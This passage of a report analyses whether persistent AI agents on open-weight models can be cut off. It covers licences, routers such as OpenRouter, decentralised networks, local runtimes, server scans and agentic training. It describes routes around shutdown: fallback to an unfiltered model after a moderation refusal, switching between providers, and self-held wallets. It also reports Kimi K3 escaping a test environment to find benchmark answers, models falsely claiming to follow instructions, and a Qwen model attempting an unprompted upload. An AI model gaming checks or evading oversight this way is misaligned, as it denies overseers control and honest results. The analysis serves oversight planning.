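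A developer can enforce a licence only against people it can identify. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 allows Meta to terminate the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. If the second firm received a termination notice, it would probably comply, because it has an address and could be sued. But someone at the firm would have to delete the file, because terminating the licence doesn't stop the file from working.

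Many licences don't give the developer even this much. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permission irrevocably to users who keep to its terms, so Microsoft couldn't have cancelled that permission just because it regretted the release. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 reserves a right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise" and calls for users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the weights contain no mechanism for remote restriction, so the developer can't exercise that right on a stranger's computer.

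A corrected release has the same weakness. When Anthropic improved Fable's classifier, every request to Fable went through the new one from the day the model returned. A developer of open weights can publish a safer version and ask people to switch. Many conscientious operators will, but those who prefer the old behaviour can keep the old version, and a forgotten agent will keep running on it because nobody is there to install the update.

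### Does removal deter casual users?

Developers can reasonably object that removal is worthwhile even if it is incomplete. Most people download a model from its official page, and many will give up or choose something else if the page is gone. A careful company may not trust a copy from an unknown account, since someone could have altered it. Much software used the official address, as the failures after Runway's deletion showed. Cosmic's agents show how long a default can last when nobody has a reason to change it.

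This is a good argument about new use, and it is strongest when a developer acts before many people have the files. It is weaker for popular models, because other people make copies easy to find. Ollama, a runtime many beginners use, kept WizardLM-2 in its library after Microsoft removed the model, so a casual user could still install it with one command. Deterring that user would have required Ollama and the main repositories to cooperate, and they had little reason to stop sharing a model whose licence allowed it.

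Deterring new downloads also doesn't stop instances that are already running. Even a casual user who downloaded the model last year has no need to look for it again. If they have forgotten the agent they built, they are even less likely than a determined attacker to notice that the developer has withdrawn the model.

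## Inference companies and routers that serve open-weight models

Many people who use open-weight models never download them, because the largest ones won't fit on an office computer. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. An operator can instead pay an inference company that has already loaded the weights onto suitable machines.

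A company that serves an open-weight model can cut off an agent much as Anthropic can, but the operator can then buy access to the same model from another company. A ban's effect depends on how many companies offer the model and how easily an agent can switch between them.

Many companies sell access to Kimi K3. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* listed 19 providers in late November 2026, up from the seven that the programmer Willison (2026) counted there when Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11, including Together, Fireworks, Amazon and Moonshot itself, but omits at least six of the companies on OpenRouter. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that K3's successor became available for download in early November.

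### One request through a router

OpenRouter is a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several inference providers. Suppose Anthropic closes the first firm's account, and the firm switches its mailbox agent to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter. It buys credit, puts an OpenRouter key in the agent's settings and changes the model name. The harness, the agent's files and the mailbox password stay the same.

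Each time the agent needs the model, the harness sends OpenRouter the key, the name `moonshotai/kimi-k3`, the prompt and a list of tools. Because the request includes tools, OpenRouter chooses only among the 17 of 19 providers that accept them. The firm can narrow the choice further by excluding a company, setting a maximum price or allowing only providers that don't store prompts.

OpenRouter then chooses among the remaining providers. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that it compares their actual prices, how fast they answer, how often they fail or run out of capacity, and whether their tool requests come back in the right format. These measurements come from recent traffic and can change the routing within minutes. OpenRouter picks a provider at random, with weights that give the best providers most of the requests. Later requests in the same conversation stay with the same provider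 while it still has the earlier text in its cache.

If the provider fails, OpenRouter picks another from the remaining ones. The firm can also name backup models for OpenRouter to try when every provider of Kimi K3 has failed. OpenRouter labels the answer with the model that produced it and charges the firm for that model. Failed attempts are normally free, although OpenRouter acknowledges that some users have reported charges for them.

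A firm that uses a router such as OpenRouter does not open an account with the company that runs the model. OpenRouter offers more than 60 providers through a single key, so the firm may not notice which one handled its request.

### When one provider refuses

Fallback mainly handles outages, which are common enough to matter. One of the Kimi K3 services on OpenRouter's November list had been available only 77% of the time. But fallback can also let an agent continue after a refusal.

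OpenRouter says it switches to a fallback model in four cases: downtime, a rate limit, a prompt too long for the first model, and a moderation flag. After a moderation flag, it recommends trying an unfiltered model. An operator could therefore list a strict hosted model first and a permissive open-weight model second, and OpenRouter would make the kind of switch that the hacker in Unit 42's investigation made by hand. This works only if the refusal arrives as an error, because OpenRouter treats a written refusal as a normal answer and passes it on.

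A deliberate ban is less predictable, because it isn't one of the four triggers. An inference company that objects to an agent can also ask OpenRouter to act against the customer. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow it to suspend a customer's access to any model at a provider's request, but don't require it to. If OpenRouter only stopped sending the agent's requests to that company, 18 other providers of Kimi K3 would remain.

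OpenRouter could shut off the agent much more effectively than any of these companies, since closing the firm's account would cut the agent off from all 19 at once. A database failure in August 2025 cut off every OpenRouter customer in the same way for about 50 minutes. OpenRouter's fallbacks couldn't help because they were part of the system that failed.

An operator can avoid depending on OpenRouter by opening accounts with several inference companies and running the routing software themselves. LiteLLM's *Router* documents one such program, which retries failed requests and moves them between providers. No single company can then stop the agent, though each can still refuse the requests it receives. Harnesses such as Hermes also let operators choose among providers, and Nous Research's *Provider Routing* shows how to rank them and exclude unwanted ones.

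Fallback between providers matters most for an agent that its operator has forgotten, because a single ban would otherwise probably stop it. If the operator set up several providers beforehand, the agent can keep switching between them until the money runs out.

An agent may instead stop running because companies no longer serve its old model. OpenRouter can remove a model at any time, and inference companies have little reason to keep expensive machines running for a model that few customers want. Artificial Analysis already marks Kimi K3 as deprecated and recommends K3.1 Pro. Companies could take a long time to drop an old model, though, since some kept selling WizardLM-2 long after Microsoft withdrew it.

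### What the developer can require

Moonshot AI has some influence over who may sell access to its K3 model, but no say in which company answers a request or which customers that company bans. The licence in *Kimi-K3* requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if their revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" and expects almost every cloud company that resells models to exceed it.

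The licence exempts services that only relay requests to models hosted by others, so a router doesn't need an agreement. Smaller inference companies and firms that run K3 for internal use don't need one either.

Depending on what the agreements say, Moonshot might be able to make a large company stop selling K3. Stopping one agent this way would take the model away from all of that company's customers, and the agent could move to a smaller seller. Moonshot could instead use the agreements to require checks for abuse. Databricks' conditions for its Kimi models serve a different purpose, barring customers from using the models to build competing products and from removing copyright notices.

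Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has gone further with GLM-5.3. According to IntuitionLabs' *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash*, companies that sell access to the model need a Z.ai security review if they and their affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion over 12 months. Very few inference companies are that large. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports 441,348 downloads of the Flash version by 2 September, compared with 94,403 of the main one.

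### Identity, payment and records

An inference company has to notice an agent to act against it, and has to recognise a returning operator to keep them out. OpenRouter's terms allow it to ask new users for an email address or other contact details, and forbid false identities and the use of several accounts to get around limits. The terms don't require an identity document at sign-up, but OpenRouter can later demand more information to check that a customer is following a provider's rules.

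Customers pay in advance, between $5 and $25,000 at a time, through Stripe or in cryptocurrency through Coinbase. Credit can expire after a year, which roughly limits how long an abandoned agent can run on a single payment. Customers can also turn on automatic top-ups, which would keep buying credit for an abandoned agent until the payment method stopped working.

Small users may not have to pay at all. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, compared free services for the security company Intezer:

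| Service | Needed for free access | Free allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Email address | 1,000 to 14,400 requests a day, depending on the model |
| Cerebras | Email address | 14,400 requests and about 1 million tokens a day on most free models |
| Mistral | Email address and verified phone number | 1 billion tokens a month |
| Cohere | Email address | 1,000 requests a month |
| Hugging Face | Email address, or no account for stricter limits | A limit for each five-minute period |
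| OpenRouter | Email address | 50 requests a day, or 1,000 after a single $10 payment |
| SambaNova | Email address | 20 requests and 200,000 tokens a day |

The mailbox agent wakes 48 times a day and usually needs several requests each time there is mail to read. OpenRouter's basic allowance would barely cover one request each time. After the $10 payment, the agent could make about 20, which is probably enough for a small firm's mailbox. The free models may be weaker than Kimi K3, but routine mail doesn't need the best model.

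The addresses can be disposable, so a banned user can replace a free account at almost no cost. Paid accounts may not reveal much more about the user. Fishbein describes middlemen who take cryptocurrency without checking identity and then fund an account with a legitimate provider. The provider can close that account, but it won't learn who used it.

Another weakness is that some providers don't keep records of prompts. OpenRouter divides providers into those that don't routinely store prompts after processing them, those that may keep them only to prevent abuse, and those that keep them for other purposes. Operators can restrict their agents to providers that don't store prompts, and many do so for good reasons, such as protecting customers' mail. But Anthropic's investigators rely on reviewing an account's past activity, and a company without stored prompts can only judge each request as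 it arrives.

OpenRouter doesn't generally store prompts either, unless the customer agrees. It may screen them, and it uses automated tools to look for known child abuse material and malware. These tools might not recognise an agent whose individual requests look harmless.

OpenRouter's terms allow it to close an account for any reason or none, with or without notice. It therefore has the legal power to stop an agent, but it often won't know that it should.

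### LameHug and PromptLock

Two malicious programs reported in 2025 used open-weight models, but only one depended on an inference service. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported LameHug in July. According to Fishbein, it sent prompts to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's API. In August, the security company ESET reported PromptLock, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

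LameHug depended on responses from Hugging Face, which could have revoked the program's access tokens or blocked requests that matched its pattern. Fishbein leaves open whether the program carried a token or registered for one after infecting a machine. If it registered for one each time, revoking a single token would have achieved less. A victim could also have blocked connections to Hugging Face. Alibaba developed the model but couldn't have shut off Hugging Face's copy.

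PromptLock needed a machine with Ollama and the model's weights. The machine could have been on the victim's network, or it could have been an outside server that the attacker reached through that network. Neither OpenAI nor any inference company had an account to close, but whoever controlled the machine could have switched it off. If the machine was outside the victim's network, cutting the connection to it would also have stopped PromptLock from using the model.

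### Decentralised inference networks

A decentralised inference network pays many independent owners to run models on their machines. A buyer sends a prompt and a payment, and the network's software assigns the work to one of the machines. If that machine's owner refuses, the software can assign the work to another owner's machine.

These networks already sell access to large models. Chutes and io.net, which draw on computing power from independent owners, are among OpenRouter's 19 providers of Kimi K3. An agent that reaches them through OpenRouter still needs an OpenRouter account, so OpenRouter can cut it off.

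An agent that deals with a network directly is harder to cut off. Hu and Fangting describe networks that sell a model's output through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out a transaction when its conditions are met. An agent can pay from its own wallet, without a bank card or a named customer. It can also keep the keys to that wallet in a sealed part of a processor, where even the person who launched the agent can't extract them. The paper's working example is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and issue cryptocurrency tokens to cover their costs.

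Smart contracts are difficult to stop. Hu and Fangting point out that halting one in 2016 took a disputed change to an entire blockchain. But a contract only arranges the purchase. A model as large as Kimi K3 has to run on machines with expensive chips, and each machine's owner can stop offering the model but can't make the other owners do the same.

The payment can also fail. Hu and Fangting mention that companies issuing stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency, can freeze the coins in a wallet. Websites that give access to a network can remove an agent too. Hu and Fangting compare these measures to quarantine, because the agent may still exist after losing its customers or its money.

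### What coordinated refusal could do

Routers and large inference companies could achieve much more together than alone by sharing details of banned accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do in some cases. An agent banned by its main provider would then lose its fallbacks too, which would probably be enough to stop a forgotten agent.

Persistent agents should also be fairly easy to recognise across accounts, because an operator who opens a new account will often reuse the same persona and instruction files. The harness puts these files into every prompt, so companies could look for their text without knowing who the operator is. But they would have to inspect customers' prompts more closely than many of them do now, and an operator who expected this could rewrite the files.

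Inference companies and routers could also withdraw a whole model. If OpenRouter and the largest sellers all dropped Kimi K3, most users would have to find a replacement, because few could run a 1.56-terabyte model themselves. This would mainly hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, so companies would be reluctant to do it without strong evidence or a government order. The Fable episode shows that they can act within hours when the government orders it.

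An agreement among the biggest companies would still leave gaps. In OpenRouter's November figures, five of the 28 services offering Kimi K3 handled about half the traffic, and none handled more than 15%. Some companies run several of these services, so the traffic is more concentrated by company than by service. But one small company outside the agreement could easily supply a single agent. That company might be in a country whose government doesn't support the ban, or it might be too small to need Moonshot's permission.

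An operator could also use stolen keys or someone's unprotected private server. If the model is small enough to run on an office computer, like the second firm's Llama, the operator doesn't need an inference company.

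## Software that runs models and persistent agents on one's own machines

The second firm's mailbox agent needs two programs on the office computer, a runtime and a harness. Anyone can download both for free.

### From weights to answers

A runtime first copies the weights from disk into memory, preferably the memory of a graphics card (GPU), which can do many multiplications at once. It then waits for requests.

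When a request arrives, the runtime passes its tokens through the model. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the runtime picks one that scores well, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer. The runtime keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, in a key-value cache, so that it does not have to recalculate the whole text each time.

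None of these steps needs an internet connection, and a model can't send anything over one without a tool. *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can* (Bartlett, 2026) discusses an example. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere reported that an open-weight Qwen model had tried, without any instruction, to upload a test string to a storage service in Beijing. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and Cohere couldn't tell whether anyone had intended it. The model had only written a request for a tool to carry out, and Cohere's test environment had no route to the internet. Developers who wanted a downloaded model to report back to them would likewise depend on the operator's harness to send the message.

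Each of the common runtimes simplified a different part of running models on one's own machines. llama.cpp removed most of the setup because it is written in plain C and C++ and needs no other software installed. It runs on Apple chips, ordinary processors, and graphics cards from several makers, and it can shrink a model's weights to fit a smaller machine.

Ollama made it easier to find and start a model. One command installs the program, and `ollama run gemma3` downloads Google's Gemma 3 and opens a chat with it. LM Studio does the same in a desktop application with a search box and a chat window, for people who don't use a command line. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, is designed for organisations with many users. It divides a GPU's memory efficiently among requests and processes them in batches, so one expensive machine can run a model for many agents.

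A model used through Ollama isn't necessarily local, because the company also offers models that run on its own machines, with names ending in `:cloud`. An agent that uses one of these depends on a provider, as the first firm's agent does.

### Changing models with one setting

A harness such as Codex can use a local model if the local server provides the API that the harness uses. The operator then only has to change the server address and model name.

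The llama.cpp server accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. *A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints*, by the programmer mvysny, shows that it can also accept requests in Ollama's format, and that all three formats use the same loaded model. Ollama provides a command that connects Claude Code, a harness written by Anthropic, to an open model that Anthropic can't stop.

OpenClaw Lab's example settings for OpenClaw contain the address of the Ollama server, a main model (gpt-oss-20b), two backup models and an API key. The key, `ollama-local`, is a placeholder, since a local Ollama server doesn't check keys. An operator could name a hosted model first and a local one as the backup, and the agent might then continue on local weights after losing the hosted model.

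An agent may work much less well after switching from a hosted model to a local one. In *Notes on migrating 35kb prompts away from Anthropic/OpenAI to Self-Hosted Ollama+opencode*, McCanna (2026) describes moving agents from hosted models to 27-billion-parameter models on a computer with 128 GB of memory. Within three minutes, the agents were repeating tool calls, rereading files and rewriting finished work. The local setup's context window, the amount of text it could hold at once, was only about 65,000 tokens, and the standing instructions took up 14% of it.

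McCanna blames the small context window rather than the size of the model, and recommends splitting the work into agents with one objective each. That explanation may be right, but McCanna didn't test a larger local model. The mailbox agent has short instructions and a routine job, so it would probably work better after the move than these agents did.

### How a harness keeps an agent going

OpenClaw's central process, the gateway, receives messages from services such as WhatsApp and Slack and starts the agent's turns. Ollama's *OpenClaw* describes a single command, `ollama launch openclaw`, that installs the program, shows a warning about the risks of giving an agent tools, and offers a choice of local and cloud models. According to Ollama, the command also installs the gateway as a daemon, a program that runs in the background without an open window.

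The operating system's service manager can start daemons when the computer starts or the user logs in, and restart them if they crash. Backup programs and printer software have relied on this for decades. If someone at the second firm closes the chat window, the agent keeps running, but they can still stop the gateway with an ordinary command or uninstall it.

If the office loses power overnight, the service manager starts the runtime and the gateway when the computer comes back on, and the gateway reads its settings and schedule from disk. The agent's instructions and notes are still in its workspace files, so it can carry on at the next half-hourly check. If the power failed partway through a task, the agent may have to start the task again, or it may not detect that the task is unfinished.

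OpenClaw can also run scheduled jobs, such as summarizing the week's mail every Friday. Before such a job starts a separate turn with a local model, OpenClaw checks whether the Ollama server is responding. If it isn't, OpenClaw records the run as skipped, but later jobs can still run if someone has restarted the server by then. Shutting down the server therefore only interrupts the agent, much as revoking an API key does. To end it, the operator also has to stop OpenClaw.

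Hermes works similarly. It keeps notes between sessions, saves instructions for tasks it has worked out how to do, and connects to Ollama through a custom address in its settings. Neither harness needs a special kind of model. The service manager can't fix a full disk, a faulty update or an expired mailbox password, any of which can still stop the agent's work.

### How much memory a model needs

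Memory is the main limit on running a model at home. Developers usually train models with 16 bits for each weight. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the model slightly less accurate, or much less accurate if too few bits are used. According to ArchWiki, the Arch Linux manual, file names include labels such as Q4, where a lower number generally means less memory.

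The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 4 bits, a 27-billion-parameter model needs 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB, compared with 54 GB at 16 bits. A trillion-parameter model needs about 500 GB at 4 bits.

Real models fit this fairly well. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, give the size of one very small model, SmolLM2, as 271 MB. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) describes a server running Llama 3.3 in 42 GB. Bartlett puts the smallest version of Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, at 233 GB. Working backwards from these sizes gives the number of bits per parameter:

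| Model | Parameters | Size | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 271 MB | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 42 GB | 4.8 |
| Mistral Large 4, smallest version | About 1 trillion | 233 GB | 1.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 4.5 |

The Llama figure is above 4 bits per weight partly because runtimes keep some weights at higher precision and store a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Adding about a fifth to the simple calculation is therefore sensible.

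The key-value cache also takes up memory, and an agent's cache is large because its prompt contains instructions, notes and the results of earlier tool calls. Ollama recommends a context window of at least 64,000 tokens for OpenClaw. NVIDIA gives 32,768 as the minimum for agents and recommends 100,000 or more.

Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, needs about 8.4 GB of memory to cache 64,000 tokens, while its weights take about 4 GB at 4 bits each. For each token, the runtime stores two sets of 1,024 numbers in each of the model's 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that comes to 2 × 1,024 × 32 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. Many newer models store less for each token, and a runtime can also quantise the cache.

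A graphics card with 24 GB, such as NVIDIA's RTX 3090, can therefore hold a 27-billion-parameter model and leave roughly 8 to 10 GB for the cache. McCanna's computer, which reserves 96 GB for AI, can hold a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A trillion-parameter model needs something like a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which have 640 GB in total. Kimi K3 is too large for that server and would need two servers, each with eight H200 chips, which have more memory.

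A model also has to run fast enough to be useful. To produce a token, the machine must read every weight the model uses for that token. McCanna's computer can read about 256 GB per second, so a 13.5 GB model can't produce more than about 19 tokens per second. Many recent models are faster because they use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in mvysny's examples, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. But all 35 billion still have to be in memory, so this design doesn't reduce the memory a model needs.

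### What one agent costs per month

Suppose each of the mailbox agent's 48 daily checks takes three requests of 10,000 tokens and keeps a 27-billion-parameter model busy for two minutes. The machine then works for 96 minutes a day and is idle for the rest.

A computer with a 24 GB card might draw 400 watts while working and 70 watts while idle. That is about 66 kilowatt-hours over 30 days, or $13 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the firm buys a $2,000 computer for the agent and keeps it for four years, that adds about $42 a month.

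Rented machines cost much more because the customer pays for idle hours too. Prices differ between companies and change quickly, so the table uses round numbers. Readers can calculate a current monthly cost by multiplying the hourly price by 720, the number of hours in a 30-day month.

| Arrangement | Assumed price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-parameter model on a computer the firm already has | 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | $13 |
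| The same model on a computer bought for the agent | $2,000 over four years, plus electricity | $55 |
| The same model on a rented 24 GB card | $0.50 an hour | $360 |
| Trillion-parameter model on eight rented H100s | $24 an hour | $17,280 |
| 27-billion-parameter model from an inference company | 20 cents per million tokens | $9 |

The agent uses only about 7% of the machine's time, so around 15 similar agents could share one rented card for about $24 each. An inference company is the cheapest option here because it shares its machines among far more customers. Small operators without a suitable computer therefore have a good financial reason to rely on a company that can cut them off.

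The costs also affect how long someone might overlook a forgotten agent. A firm would probably investigate an unexplained charge of $360 a month, and certainly one of $17,280, but it might never notice an extra $13 on an office electricity bill. The harness may not show the expense either, since OpenClaw Lab's documentation sets the cost of all Ollama models to zero.

### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

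No one has counted the agents that run on downloaded weights. The best-known evidence about self-hosted models comes from SentinelLABS, the research team at the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. They looked for Ollama servers that anyone could reach. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so the owners must have opened these servers up, often by changing one setting and probably often by accident.

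SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News puts China's share at a little over 30%. Most hosts were visible only briefly, and 36% appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations.

More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool use, and 26% had models designed to reason in several steps. 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantisations the researchers observed, and 16-bit formats 19%. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, followed closely by 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion. At least 201 hosts used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The researchers also identified about 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time and ran an average of 1.8 models.

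Almost half the hosts had a model that could work in an agent, but the tool-use figure doesn't measure how many hosts used one that way. Ollama lists tool use as a property of a model if the model's prompt format has a place for describing tools. A newly downloaded Llama 3.1 is therefore listed as supporting tool use even if no harness ever calls it. SentinelLABS goes too far when it interprets the figure as a sign that many of these systems connect to outside software.

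The scan also misses most of the agents that matter here. If the second firm keeps Ollama's default setting, its server won't appear in any scan. The researchers didn't look for other runtimes either, such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and vLLM, which Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* lists with their usual network ports.

### Other counts of exposed servers

The total of 175,108 is also much larger than the number of servers online at any one time. Xu and colleagues scanned for Ollama servers almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses in total but only 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Some of those servers probably stayed online under a new address, since home connections and rented machines often change addresses.

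Several other groups have published counts. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covers a single day. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) uses a search of Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives an estimate in a security warning. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the newest count, by the security company Rapid7.

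| Source | Date of count | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 |
| Cornelißen, from Rapid7's scan | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

Cyera's estimate is more than ten times any of the others, so it's probably not a count of servers online at one time. The rest suggest that between several thousand and 25,000 are usually reachable. Rapid7's figure doesn't show that the number has fallen by half since February, because the groups searched in different ways. Censys, for example, removed about half of its original total because those hosts looked like decoys that security researchers set up to trap attackers.

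Most of these servers were not doing much. Only 1,500 of the 10,600 that Censys tested responded to a simple question. When insecurestack checked 254 servers in the European Union, 8% to 12% had a model loaded in memory. Ollama normally unloads a model after five idle minutes, so even the mailbox agent's model would be in memory only about a quarter of the time. Some of these servers could therefore have been running agents even though few had a model loaded, but the low share is not evidence that many were.

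Most of the models were small. About 76% of the running models in Censys's count took up less than 5 GB, and just over 1% took up more than 50 GB. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the most common model was SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, which is far too small to do an agent's work reliably. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 servers a day. Xu and colleagues suggest that people installed a common model and then left the server alone. Strangers may have added SmolLM2 to some of the servers, since an open Ollama server lets anyone add a model.

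There is better evidence that owners neglect these servers. Xu and colleagues followed servers with outdated software through five security problems and found that at most 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the study. Rapid7 found signs of outside interference on 54.8% of the servers in its November scan, including marker files that strangers had left in June. But a neglected runtime differs from a forgotten agent because it does nothing unless a harness sends it requests.

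An agent can also use a model running on someone else's machine. The Hacker News describes a criminal operation, which Pillar Security uncovered, that looked for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access to them. An agent could run this way without its operator paying for a machine, while the server's owner paid for the electricity. If the owner noticed, they could stop it by closing the server to outsiders. According to Cornelißen, 79% of the servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one of Ollama's cloud models, which run on the provider's machines, although it isn't known how many servers were signed in to an account that could use them.

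The closest thing to a count of agents is a count of the harnesses that run them. *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found two exposed OpenClaw control panels on 11 January 2026, six days after OpenClaw released the feature, and 85,478 by 7 April. The April figure is several times the number of Ollama servers in most of the daily counts. However, an exposed control panel doesn't show whether the agent behind it is active or whether its model runs locally. Many of these agents probably used hosted models, as in OpenClaw's own examples, so the model providers could still have cut them off.

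## Open-weight models trained to use tools

OpenClaw can wake an agent every half hour, but how well the agent does its job still depends on the model behind it. Most of the models on the exposed Ollama servers were small, and McCanna's agents started repeating themselves within minutes of moving to a local model. Since mid-2025, developers of open-weight models have put much of their effort into training them to use tools over long tasks.

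### Why a good chatbot can be a poor agent

Suppose a customer emails the second firm to ask whether an order has shipped. A model that chats well can write a courteous reply, but the agent must also find the answer. It must pick the order database rather than the calendar, write its request in the exact format the database accepts, and read the result, which may be a page of codes and dates. If the database returns an error, the agent should correct the order number or search by name rather than repeat the request or make up a shipping date. After these steps, it must still follow the firm's instruction to have a person approve any refund.

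A tool request with a missing bracket fails, possibly with nobody watching, whereas a reader can overlook a clumsy sentence in a chat. Mistakes also add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, and 100 steps only about 37%. Not every mistake ruins a task, so a model that notices and repairs its errors can succeed much more often than these figures suggest.

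Ordinary training text doesn't teach these skills well because the web has plenty of conversations and finished programs, but few records of someone choosing a tool, reading its output and trying something else. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on an earlier Kimi model, describes such behaviour as rare in natural data and costly to scale. Developers therefore make their own examples. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), explains that each example has to be a whole trajectory rather than just a question paired with an answer. A trajectory is the full sequence of requests, results and replies in a task.

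### How Moonshot made its training examples

Moonshot built an automated pipeline that produced tens of thousands of these trajectories for Kimi K2. Language models played nearly every part in it.

To start the pipeline, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated more than 20,000 artificial ones. The real tools were all written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models. For the artificial tools, Moonshot divided broad areas such as financial trading and robot control into specific applications, then wrote a description and an interface for each tool.

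Next, Moonshot created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools. It gave each agent tasks ranging from simple to complex. Each task had a rubric that set out what counted as success, how the agent should use its tools and what to check along the way.

The agents then attempted their tasks in a simulation. One model played the user, with its own personality and writing style. A simulator imitated the tools and tracked the agent's changes, so a booking the agent cancelled stayed cancelled. It also returned occasional failures and partial results. In the shipping question, for example, the simulated customer might give a wrong order number, the database search might return nothing, and the agent might search by name instead.

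Finally, another model judged each trajectory against the rubric. Moonshot threw away the trajectories that failed and trained Kimi K2 to reproduce the rest, much as a model learns to predict any other text.

This method is cheap and covers far more situations than real systems could, but a simulated database behaves only as a model predicts a database would. A lenient judge can also accept bad examples. Moonshot acknowledges the problem with simulation, and for programming tasks it used real machines to run the agent's code and check whether the tests passed.

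Developers have since made the simulations more demanding. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on another family of open models, describes a pipeline that takes only the name of a field, such as flight booking, and builds a working environment and a set of verified tasks. Some tasks leave out one to three important details, so the agent has to ask for them. This training would help the mailbox agent, which should ask a customer for a missing order number rather than guess.

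*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) finds that synthetic data is central to agent training in the technical reports on five model families, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2. None of the five developers published the data. An operator who downloads one of these models gets its skills but can't easily check what the training examples taught it.

### Learning from checkable outcomes

After a model has learned to imitate good trajectories, it can be trained further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works best when a program can check the outcome. For software engineering, Moonshot took bug reports and proposed changes from GitHub and paired them with tests that a correct solution had to pass. Its system could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once.

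Kimi K2 makes several attempts at each problem. For each attempt, training tries to reduce this quantity:

(r − r̄ − τ · log(p₁/p₀))²

Here r is the attempt's score and r̄ is the average score across all attempts at that problem. The model assigned the attempt probability p₀ before the update and p₁ after it, and τ limits how much the model changes in one update.

Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times, and two of its fixes pass the tests. Those two score 1, the other six score 0, and the average is 0.25. The difference r − r̄ is 0.75 for a successful attempt and −0.25 for a failed one, so training can shrink the quantity by making the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts had passed, or all eight had failed, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing about which approach works. Moonshot therefore selected mathematics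 and logic problems of moderate difficulty.

Some attempts at agent tasks take far longer than others. Moonshot pauses the longest ones and resumes them in the next round of training so they don't hold up the rest. It also sets a length limit for each response and penalises the model for exceeding it.

Many useful tasks have no test for success. For these, Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and Moonshot kept adjusting the model's judgement using tasks with checkable results. Such comparisons are weaker evidence of success than a passed test, and much of an office agent's work has no test.

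A model can also learn to satisfy a check without doing the work. Moonshot added a step to catch answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction, but the problem persisted in later models. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and looked online for a benchmark's answers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

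### Reasoning between tool calls

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. An agent benefits from doing this again after each tool result, because the result may show that the plan was wrong. The first Kimi K2 answered without such reasoning. Moonshot added it in Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025.

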